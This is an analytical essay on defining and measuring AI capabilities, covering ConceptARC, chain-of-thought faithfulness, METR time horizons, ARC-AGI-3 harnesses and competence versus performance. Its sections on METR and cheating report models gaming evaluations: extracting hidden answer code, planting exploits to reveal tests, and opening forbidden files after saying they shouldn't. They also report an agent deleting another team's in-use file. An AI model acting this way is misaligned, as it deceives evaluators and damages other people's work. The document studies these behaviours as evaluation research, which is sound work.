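The rules also vary from one run to the next. When the researchers gave the models 48 of the puzzles three times, the overall proportions hardly changed, but a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases. A process-defined claim about such a model therefore has to be about how often it uses a procedure.

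The psychologist Robert Bornstein's process-focused model of validity sets a higher standard. In his model, a test is valid to the degree that researchers can show test-takers engaging in the psychological processes that the researchers predicted from the nature of the test and its setting. The evidence comes from experiments that alter the test conditions, whereas traditional validation correlates scores with an external criterion, often a self-report. Bornstein calls the traditional approach outcome-based and wants to add to it rather than replace it. "Outcome" here means the external criterion, so his outcome-based validation is not the same as an outcome-defined construct. ConceptARC meets the prediction part of his standard, because its designers wrote down the intended rules. Meeting the rest requires an experiment that alters the test conditions and checks whether the model's behaviour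 changes as the predicted process implies.

### Tampering with written reasoning

Current reasoning models write out their reasoning at length, in a text called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the steps in this text match the reasoning mechanisms the model actually uses. The rules that models stated for ConceptARC are separate from the chain of thought because they were part of the models' answers.

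Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested faithfulness by editing a model's written working and checking whether its answer changed. For example, a model adding 7 + 8 as part of a longer sum writes 5 and carries 1. A researcher changes this to "carries 2" and lets the model continue. If its answer changes from 85 to 95, it was using the written carry. If it still answers 85, it either ignored the working or noticed the mistake and corrected it without saying so. They found that models relied heavily on their working for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others, and that larger and more capable models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks studied.

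Those models are older than today's reasoning models, which seem to be more faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that models trained to think at length are generally more faithful, though not entirely. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study that found the same for three reasoning models, but with only one kind of test. In that test, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question and check whether the model mentions using it. If the model follows the hint without mentioning it, its explanation has left out something that affected the answer, but an explanation that mentions the hint may still leave out other influences.

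*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports a more general objection from Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank, that such tests may measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, and not how it works internally. The objection is strongest against checks like the comparison of rules with grids. Editing a model's written working is a better test, because it can show that the answer depends on the text. This is enough for a process definition whose steps are coarse enough to be written out, such as adding in columns. It doesn't show how the model gets from one written step to the next, and it can't be used on a model that writes nothing down. An untested explanation can be wrong; Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described carrying a 1 when its circuits did something else.

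### Altering items and studying errors

A tester can also change an item so that the intended process still works but a suspected shortcut fails. In one ConceptARC puzzle, several shapes overlap and the solver has to find the one at the bottom of the pile. Claude's rule was to pick the colour that fills the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule works in the demonstrations and would also work on the puzzle's other test grids, so the tester would need a different kind of grid to expose it, such as one with a thin, sparse shape on top of the pile.

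Beger and colleagues tested a later model, GPT-5.2, after replacing the puzzles' ten colour numbers with symbols such as "!" and "?". In two runs on the original ARC puzzles, accuracy fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to 17% in one run and 13% in the other. They suggest that the model has overfitted to the numbers because it trained on puzzles in that form.

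That is a plausible reading of a preliminary result, but the symbols might also be harder for the model to process, whatever rule it uses. Reassigning the ten digits to different colours would be a useful comparison, because the characters would stay familiar. How much the drop matters again depends on the definition. A user who always enters grids as digits can ignore it, but under an outcome definition that covers any encoding, the symbol versions count too.

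Using more test grids per puzzle helps distinguish a model that has the rule from one that is often lucky. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles, partly because the originals have been public since 2023 and recent models may have been trained on them. Each of their 1,600 puzzles has ten test grids. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of puzzles. A model that had the correct rule for 63% of puzzles and always applied it correctly would get all ten right on 63% of them, while one with an independent 63% chance on every grid would do so on about 1%.

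The actual result is between the two, and slips could explain part of the shortfall. A model that always had the right rule but miscopied one grid in twenty would get all ten right only 60% of the time. To tell slips from wrong rules, a researcher has to look at the wrong grids. One misplaced cell suggests a slip, while a grid that exactly follows a different rule suggests that the model used that rule. Error patterns become less useful as models improve, since a model that scores 98% on 400 items makes only eight errors.

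The new puzzles also suggest that a concept score may depend on features of the puzzles other than the concept. Counting was Gemini 2.5 Pro's best concept on the original ConceptARC, at 87%, and Qwen3.5-27B's worst on the new set, at 33%. The models are different, so this isn't a clean comparison. But Beger and colleagues note that counting puzzles in the original often need only a tiny output grid, which makes them easy to complete. The high counting score may therefore partly reflect how easy small grids are to draw.

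### Looking inside the model

Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations of the puzzles clustered mainly by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removal or movement. They clustered much less by the benchmark's own concepts, such as "inside and outside". Puzzles about moving objects often clustered together even when they belonged to different concepts and had quite different rules.

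This is some evidence that the models form abstractions that differ somewhat from the ones the benchmark's labels suggest. It doesn't show that the models lack a concept of containment. To recolour everything inside a box, a solver has to pick out the objects inside it and then recolour them, and a representation of the whole puzzle could reflect the recolouring more strongly even if the model picks out the objects correctly. A cluster by itself also doesn't show that the model uses the information in it to produce an answer. To show that, researchers need to change the representation and see whether the answer changes accordingly, as Anthropic's researchers did for addition.

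Experiments of this kind give the most direct evidence about process, but they require access to a model's internals. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models whose parameters are public. For a proprietary model, outside testers can usually use only its answers, its written reasoning and its behaviour on altered items, unless the developer runs the experiments itself or gives them access.

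## Outcome definitions that limit how the result may be reached

An exam that forbids phones or a memory test that forbids notes counts a result only if the candidate reached it by permitted means, but lets the candidate choose among those means. A tester may be able to apply the same kind of rule to a model without seeing inside it. She may still be able to tell whether it looked up the answers online, which for many purposes is all she needs to know about its method.

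In competitive swimming, freestyle resembles an outcome definition with permitted means, because its rules exclude some procedures but require none. Swimmers may use any stroke, but they may not pull on the lane rope or swim whole lengths underwater. Breaststroke resembles a process definition, because its rules prescribe how the arms and legs move.

An outcome definition with exclusions differs from a process definition in how it treats new methods. A newly invented stroke is legal in freestyle unless it breaks one of the rules, whereas breaststroke allows only the prescribed movements. Likewise, a definition of addition that bars only calculators and stored tables of whole sums admits the two parallel pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which few testers would have thought of. Requiring column addition amounts to excluding every other way of adding, so a tester who adds exclusions until only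 column addition is left has written a process definition, even if she words it as a list of exclusions.

The evidence required also differs, because a tester who only limits the means has to show that the test-taker didn't use a forbidden procedure, but not which procedure produced the answer. This is fairly easy when the forbidden aid is a card hidden in a sleeve or a website recorded in a log, and harder when the test-taker has memorised the items.

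Some requirements that look like limits on means are part of the result. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. It is simpler to say that the agent failed to deliver what the user wanted, which was more space without losing anything in use, than to say that it used a forbidden method. By contrast, a model that copies the right answer from a hidden file does deliver the right answer, so only a rule about means can exclude it.

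### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a definition of this kind in its best-known measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt most of them, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits a logistic curve to the model's results, which we can write as

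$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. This is the Rasch model with a slope added and the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty.

The substitution is imperfect. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as difficult for the systems as 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

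Models can work differently from people on the tasks used to measure a time horizon, and they usually finish much faster, so a time horizon doesn't describe how long a model works. But METR doesn't accept every pass. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score its final submission.

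### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. It normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the results under two other rules. Suppose a model attempts one task six times. It succeeds honestly once, fails honestly twice, and passes by cheating three times.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Sol's 50% time horizon (95% interval) | What the rule measures |
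|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1 of 6, or 17% | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | How often the model succeeds by permitted means when it can also cheat |
| Discarded | 1 of 3, or 33% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | How often it succeeds in the runs where it doesn't cheat |
| Success | 4 of 6, or 67% | Over 270 hours | How often it passes, by any means |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. That is over two and a half years of progress at the original paper's rate of one doubling every seven months, and a year and a half even at the rate of one every four months given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

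METR considers none of the three estimates robust. The 270-hour estimate is far above the range METR regards as reliable, which ends at 16 hours. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Discarding the runs with cheating leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval for the 71-hour estimate extends to more than five working years.

The 11.3-hour figure comes from METR's standard method, and its interval isn't unusually wide. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a proportionally wider one, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The problem is that Sol's figure depends heavily on what the reviewers detect and how they classify it. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based this conclusion on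 other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

More long tasks would narrow the intervals, and Newsroom America reports that METR added some in November 2026. But they wouldn't settle which rule to use, because the rules measure different things. A firm that wants an assistant to work unsupervised has good reason to count cheating as failure, since it can't use an honest solution that the model could have produced but didn't. That rule can still understate what the model can do by permitted means, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly.

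Discarding the runs corrects for this only if cheating is unrelated to how an honest attempt would have gone. If a model succeeds honestly in two of six runs and cheats in the other four because it is stuck, discarding those four gives a success rate of 100%, although its honest rate is 33%. Models do sometimes cheat after getting stuck. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) describes a Claude Opus model that failed seven times to design a protein and then found a file of another agent's designs. The model wrote that it shouldn't look at them, but opened the file anyway.

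CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, plants shortcuts in tasks without explicitly forbidding them. Leaving the rule against shortcuts unstated is reasonable in a test of whether models recognise what a task is for. In a test of skill, it means the model must also guess which methods the tester permits.

Stating the rule reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under the basic instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. When the instructions listed prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Testers who enforce the same exclusion may therefore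 get different scores depending on whether they announce it first.

### What the harness supplies

Testers also limit how a model can reach the result by choosing its harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and prompts during a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

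Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but those two runs used different reasoning settings. With both at the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness alone made a difference of 36 points. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI had argued in July that the official harness lowered its models' scores. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has a commercial interest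 in higher scores and recommends the settings it uses in its own products, but ARC Prize's results for Astra also support its argument.

ARC Prize now reports both a Standard harness score and a Provider Adapter score because they measure different abilities. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. Both abilities are defined by outcome, but they differ in the means a model may use to reach it.

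Neither harness reproduces the conditions of the human tests. People kept their train of thought between moves but had no scratch pad, while a model in the Standard harness keeps its notes but loses the rest of its reasoning. ARC Prize also describes tests with a third harness, in which Astra could run code and wrote a maze solver and other programs for particular games. It treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

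A score is easy to misread when it is reported without naming the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, of which only Sol's score used the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol.

Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating whole systems despite this dependence on the harness, because developers often don't disclose how their systems work, the parts may not be separable, and a model tested alone may perform differently from the product people use. These are good reasons, but the resulting score describes the whole system, not the model alone. ARC Prize's results support the claim that Astra solves these games with the Provider Adapter. The claim needs to mention the adapter because it made a difference of 36 points.

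### Chollet's charge for resources

A tester can also permit a means but count its use against the score. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to judging a system by its skill at a task, because a developer can produce that skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. We can infer some general ability from a person's skill at chess, since nobody is born knowing the game and the player must have used such an ability to learn it. We can't infer the same from the skill of a program built to play chess.

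Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill across a range of tasks. Greatly simplified, the credit for reaching a given level of skill on one task is

$$\text{credit} \propto \frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered, and priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with. If two systems master equally novel games from the same starting knowledge, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent.

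Chollet has called intelligence a process and skill its output. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, one speaker replies that he always thought of intelligence as a capacity. Chollet's definition fits the speaker's view better, because a system can be efficient whatever algorithm it learns by. It is an outcome definition in which the resources used are part of the outcome. Measuring intelligence this way still requires information about the system's history, which outsiders often lack for commercial models.

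ARC-AGI-3 measures part of this efficiency by counting moves. With the Provider Adapter at the maximum setting, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. The count covers experience within the game but not in training. A developer could train a model on thousands of similar games, which would improve its efficiency score instead of lowering it. Keeping the test games private reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

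### Which exclusions are principled

The most basic reason a tester could exclude a means of reaching the outcome is that it would undermine the conclusion she wants to draw. She could also exclude a means because it won't be available where people use the system, which matters when the score is supposed to predict performance in use, or because it gives one side of a comparison an advantage, which matters when the score is supposed to rank test-takers.

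Whether a test should allow a calculator depends on its purpose. A firm that wants correct accounts will run its model with a calculator, so its test should allow one. A researcher who wants to know how accurately the model itself does arithmetic has to forbid calculators, even if every deployed version will have one. Either test can be fair, because fairness requires only that human participants have the same tools as the models, which Burnell and colleagues recommend.

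Test rules should treat web search separately from the published answers it can find. Burnell and colleagues point out that if a model can search for historical events, a test of its memory becomes a test of searching. That may not matter to a museum that wants its visitors' questions answered. In Kouremetis's cybersecurity tasks, some models searched for published solutions to the exercises. A professional testing a company's defences could also search the web, but would be unlikely to find a published solution for that company's network. If the score is meant to predict such work, the tester should exclude published solutions and allow other searches. Writing new tasks would do this better than disconnecting the model from the web.

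Brute-force sampling means producing many attempts and keeping one that works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred. A mathematician with software that checks proofs can make use of repeated attempts, so a definition that forbids them would understate what she can get from the model. They don't help a patient who asks about a dose and can't tell which of a hundred answers is right.

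METR runs each task six times but uses the average success rate, so extra attempts don't raise the expected score. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If METR had counted a task as solved after one success, GPT-5 would have solved about two-thirds of these tasks. The formula for six independent attempts, each with an even chance of success, would have predicted 98%, so it can greatly exaggerate the gain from repeated attempts when the model can't do some of the tasks.

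For a fair comparison, the tester also has to decide whether to equalise attempts, time or money. ARC-AGI-3's move count penalises brute force within a game, and ARC Prize reports that brute-force approaches still need many more moves than people do. But the count excludes computation between moves, so a model that tried out thousands of moves in its reasoning before making one could score very well and still be very expensive to run.

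## Competence and performance in comparisons of humans and machines

GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness. One possible interpretation is that the model could play these games all along and the Standard harness prevented it from doing so. This interpretation relies on a distinction between competence, which is what a system is able to do, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion under particular limits.

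The distinction between competence and performance comes from linguistics, where competence is a speaker's knowledge of the language and performance is the use of language in actual situations, which depends on competence and many other factors. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) wrote that linguistic theory is mainly about an ideal speaker-listener, who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by limited memory, distraction and errors. Most English speakers get lost in "The bread the boy the dog chased dropped was stale", but with time and a pencil they can work out that the dog chased the boy, who dropped the bread, because they know the grammar and lack only the memory to apply it in a single reading.

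### Rules inside the system or success in good conditions

People who compare humans with machines use "competence" in two senses. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) uses it to mean the internal rules and states that explain a capacity, so his claims about competence are claims about process. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use it to mean a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, which is close to an outcome definition. They chose this wording to avoid the possible objection that only people have knowledge.

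The machine with a table of all 8,100 two-digit sums is competent in the second sense, since it always meets the standard, but it contains no rule for adding. Millière and Rathkopf would disagree that it is competent, because they say a giant lookup table couldn't handle new cases. That is true of a table with gaps, but this one already covers every case unless the range of sums grows.

However, according to work that Millière and Rathkopf cite, a small network trained to do clock arithmetic (in which 9 + 5 is 2) can develop a general method and still do badly on new sums, because answers it memorised earlier interfere until further training removes them. The network already has the competence in Firestone's sense. Whether it also has competence in the sense of what it can do under "ideal conditions" depends on whether those conditions may include deleting the memorised answers from the network,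 which rewording a question cannot do.

Ideal conditions also can't mean the best conditions imaginable. Given a dictionary, a grammar book and unlimited time, most adults could translate a page of Finnish, but we wouldn't say they know Finnish. Chomsky could set memory aside because he had a view about what belongs to grammar, whereas an agency that hires simultaneous interpreters would treat memory as part of the ability.

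### Firestone's three remedies

Firestone, a psychologist, writes mainly about networks that recognise images. He thinks two systems with similar competence can behave differently if they work under different limits, so it is unsafe to conclude from the networks' bizarre mistakes, as some researchers have, that they process information very differently from people. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They apparently know something about gravity but lack the motor control to act on it. Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines equally fair.

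Researchers can give machines human limits. A tiny change to a photograph's pixels can make a network misclassify it, even when people see no difference. But the network receives the exact pixel values, while people see the photograph through a screen and their eyes, both of which lose detail. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that still fooled them. To make these networks classify a cat as a dog, the researchers had to alter the picture so much that it looked doglike to people too, and people who glimpsed it called it a dog. So at least part of the original difference came from the eye. Firestone allows that other differences may be more fundamental.

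Researchers can also give people a machine's limits. Some networks confidently label patterns of visual noise as a crossword puzzle, for example. A person would describe stripes and swirls, but the network has to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer "none of these". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the networks' labels, people agreed with the networks more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) disputes the analysis, though the journal's reviewers noted that its re-analysis still found some agreement above chance. Such agreement is limited evidence that people and networks see the images alike. With two labels to choose from, 55% agreement over enough trials beats chance, and a person can prefer "crossword puzzle" to "bagel" just because crosswords have straight lines.

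A fair test sometimes has to use different materials for people and machines. Ullman and colleagues showed people smaller and smaller pieces of photographs and found that accuracy dropped sharply at a critical size. Networks' accuracy on the same pieces fell gradually, so the researchers concluded that people rely on discrete features and networks don't. But they had selected the pieces by testing people. When Funke and colleagues used the networks' own responses to select pieces, the networks' accuracy dropped sharply too. People and networks still need different pieces, but this difference is smaller than the one Ullman and colleagues had claimed.

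Firestone's remedies can also confirm a difference in competence. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance. People need six examples to learn one of these problems, while the best network wasn't significantly above chance after a million. Firestone concludes that these networks probably lack the competence, because human limits can't explain why people did better, people and networks had the same two labels, and nobody had tailored the shapes to people. The networks date from before 2020, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but the reasoning applies to any comparison.

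### Giving models the preparation that people had

Similar problems arise with language models. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people were better than models at matching verbs to subjects in nested sentences, as when "was" has to agree with "bread" across two other clauses. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Andrew Lampinen noticed in 2023 that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When he put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been given.

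This result undermines the original comparison, which set trained people against unprepared models, and supports a fairly narrow claim about competence, that these models can do the task after seeing a few examples. The examples may have shown the models what to do, or they may have taught them a shortcut for this type of sentence. The same is true of the training that people received. Under an outcome definition that allows brief preparation, it doesn't matter which of these happened. But equal scores don't establish whether models have rules for nesting clauses, so a linguist studying that question needs other evidence.

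### When the question is harder than the task

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrow the idea of a task demand from child psychology. A task demand is a difficulty added by a test that is unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure. Hu and Frank gave 13 models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, two tests of each of four abilities, one more demanding than the other.

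One grammar item pairs "Rachelle had bought that chair" with "Rachelle had bought that chairs". A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so a researcher can check whether the correct one gets the higher probability. Or she can prompt the model to answer "1" or "2" for the more grammatical sentence, which also requires it to interpret the question.

| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test | Does the gap shrink in larger models? |
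|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Write the digits that complete a pattern | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Reflective reasoning | Write the answer to a trick question | Compare the probabilities of the right answer and the tempting one | Not significantly |
| Word prediction | Predict a text's last word when asked what comes next | Predict it directly from the text | Yes (p = 0.005) |
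| Grammar | Say which sentence is more correct | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Yes (p = 0.046) |

Hu and Frank expected smaller models to suffer more from the demanding tests, as younger children do. Except for word prediction, where they compared log probabilities, they measured the gap between the two tests as

$$\ln\frac{p_L}{1-p_L} - \ln\frac{p_H}{1-p_H}$$

where p_L is a model's accuracy on the less demanding test and p_H its accuracy on the more demanding one. They also tested one model at ten points during its training, on analogies and word prediction, and found that the less demanding tests revealed its abilities earlier.

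Lucky guesses could explain part of this pattern. In both reasoning tests, only the less demanding version lists the possible answers, so a model can get some right by guessing. Suppose there are two options, and a model can produce 5% of the answers unaided and picks at random otherwise. It scores 52.5% with options and 5% without, a gap of 3.0 in log odds. A model that can produce half the answers unaided scores 75% and 50%, a gap of 1.1. The gap shrinks as the models improve, even though the version without options doesn't underestimate either model's ability.

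The other two abilities avoid this problem. Both grammar tests offer two options, but the grammar result is only just significant. Word prediction provides the strongest evidence because it involves no list of answers. All 13 models also lacked the further training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions, so such questions are probably much less of an obstacle for current chatbots.

### Too little computation or a missing prerequisite

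Millière and Rathkopf call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a failed test always shows a lack of competence. They discuss failures caused by awkward questions and by limits on computation. Some problems need more sequential steps than a model can carry out while producing a single word, so it may fail if it has to answer at once but succeed if it can write out its working.

In 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model scored higher on hard mathematics and science questions when they let it write more before answering. In the same year, Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat its internal computation without writing anything. One test item described someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. The model had to identify what was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct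 answer, "glow sticks". In both cases, a tester who allowed little computation would have underestimated what the model could do.

More computation doesn't always help much. GPT-6 Astra did almost as well on ARC-AGI-3 with reasoning set to "none", provided it had the Provider Adapter. It did worse with the Standard harness, presumably because it could carry so little forward from earlier moves.

To find out what is holding a model back, a tester can supply what she thinks is missing. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that process images as well as text, defines a model's capability on a task X as

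$$\text{Cap}(X; a) = P(X = 1 \mid do(A = a))$$

Here X = 1 means that the model succeeds, and "do" means that the tester sets A, the state of the prerequisites. She can let the model do the prerequisite tasks itself, give it correct results for them, or give it false ones. The paper calls the model's success rates in these conditions natural, intrinsic and resilience capability, respectively. Beger and colleagues did something similar when they gave o3 the ConceptARC puzzles as text, which largely removed the need to read an image and more than doubled its score.

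Intrinsic capability resembles competence in the outcome sense, with the favourable conditions specified. But the tester has to decide beforehand which tasks are prerequisites. Someone who considers reading the grid part of the ability will say the higher score measures something else.

This kind of check also keeps people from explaining away every failure. A critic who blames a model's failure on an unhelpful prompt should be able to write a better one, and if the model still fails, that explanation becomes less plausible. The same allowances have to apply to people. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against "anthropofabulation", scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. Comparing a model's first attempt with Chomsky's ideal speaker would be an example, since actual speakers also get confused by the sentence about the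 bread.

### Competence with an unfamiliar mechanism

Some critics deny that a model has a competence, even when it performs as well as people, because it works differently. Millière and Rathkopf call this "mechanistic chauvinism". These critics assume that any substantial departure from the human strategy shows that the model's solution lacks generality. Millière and Rathkopf reply that a model with a general algorithm for addition can be competent even if people use a different one. The two pathways Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition don't carry digits, but whether they are general enough depends on how well they work on unfamiliar sums.

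Millière and Rathkopf accept human cognition as a starting point that helps researchers decide what to look for in models, but they don't think it should set necessary conditions for competence. An objector might say it is the right standard because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and models learn from text that people wrote. Millière and Rathkopf add that if the definition of a competence includes the physical material, no silicon machine could have any human competence, and no experiment would be needed to show this. They therefore want researchers to describe competences at the level of algorithms.

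Their argument is a good reason to leave neurons out of a definition, but it doesn't rule out requiring a particular algorithm. The definition "adds column by column and carries" mentions no material, and an ordinary computer program can satisfy it. Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently doesn't satisfy it, and Anthropic's researchers had to do experiments to find that out. A process-defined construct can therefore require a particular mechanism while whether a machine has that mechanism remains an empirical question.

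The tester needs a reason for the requirement. A teacher planning lessons on carrying has one, and so does a scientist who wants to use an image network to study human vision. Firestone describes networks that classify a picture of a cat with elephant's skin as an elephant, because they rely on texture where people rely on shape. Such a network is a poor model of how people recognise animals, even if it is accurate on ordinary photographs. The chauvinist's mistake is to infer outcomes from this kind of finding without testing them, for example by claiming that the network will do badly on new photographs.

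### Success whenever the model tries

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) ask which conditions count and reach their answer by correcting simpler ones.

1. A model can do something if it does it once. This is too generous, because a program that outputs random words has some chance of producing any text.
2. A model can do something if it does it reliably under some background conditions, such as a suitable prompt. This allows for competence without performance, but the prompt may give the answer away. If a user tells a model to reply "57" to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will be right without adding.
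3. A model can do something if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across the range of queries whenever it tries.

A model "tries" to add if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding, which doesn't require the model to have intentions. Harding and Sharadin suggest a test with two checks: the answer should change if the tester changes 23 to 24, and it should stay the same if she replaces "+" with "plus". The model that always outputs "57" fails the first check.

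Harding and Sharadin's evaluation procedure discards outputs that aren't attempts and measures success among the rest, much as METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs. The procedure has a similar weakness, because a model that attempts only easy queries will look more capable than it is. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of queries.

The table of 8,100 sums passes Harding and Sharadin's test. Its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording, provided that software translates the wording into a sum. They accept this sort of result, and say that a man who had memorised every Ming vase could fairly be said to detect forgeries. Their analysis is mainly an outcome definition. It excludes luck, answers in the prompt and memorised test items, but not a lookup table that covers the whole range. They also allow a tester to define success by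 a model's internal states, for example by requiring it to perform a certain computation. She could then exclude the table, but she would have added the process requirement herself.

A model that never tries is a harder case. Suppose developers train a model to refuse hateful requests so thoroughly that no prompt gets it to comply. Perhaps it would succeed if it tried, but it seems natural to say that the training removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that the action be practically available to the model, which they would judge by how likely the model is to do it.

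### Success only after further training

Suppose a model fails to add Roman numerals with every prompt its testers can think of. They train it further on a hundred examples, and it then gets 95% of new sums right. Did it have the capability before the further training?

Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and parameters. Training changes the parameters, so a model that succeeds after training is a different model from the original. By their definition, the original had the capability only if, under some background conditions, it would have reliably succeeded when it tried. The testers may have missed the prompt that would have shown this. Harding and Sharadin consider success after very little training to be indirect evidence that the original had the capability. They suggest that the computation needed for this training could measure how hard the capability is to bring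 out.

Evidence that a model needs little training can mislead. A pupil who adds in columns but always forgets to carry may need only a five-minute lesson, because she already knows nearly everything else. Before the lesson, though, she would have answered 75 to 47 + 38 no matter how quiet the room was or how much time she had. Similarly, a model that needs only a little training may still have lacked something essential to the task.

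Success rates from before the training help to some extent. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates tasks that a model has practically no chance of solving from those it solves reliably, with an uncertain region between them. If the original model added Roman numerals correctly in 5% of attempts, and those answers changed appropriately with the numbers, the training may have made it use an existing procedure more often. Complete failure is harder to interpret. If all n independent attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, so a thousand failures are compatible with a rate of 0.3%. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a rate that low wouldn't amount to a capability unless the model succeeded reliably under other conditions.

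A tester who uses a process definition would compare the two models' internal workings. If the original model already converted the numerals into quantities and added them but failed to write the result, it had the process, and training only connected that process to the output. If the conversion first appeared during training, the process is new. An employer who will use only the trained version doesn't need to know which happened, and neither does someone worried about misuse of a model that anybody can download and train.

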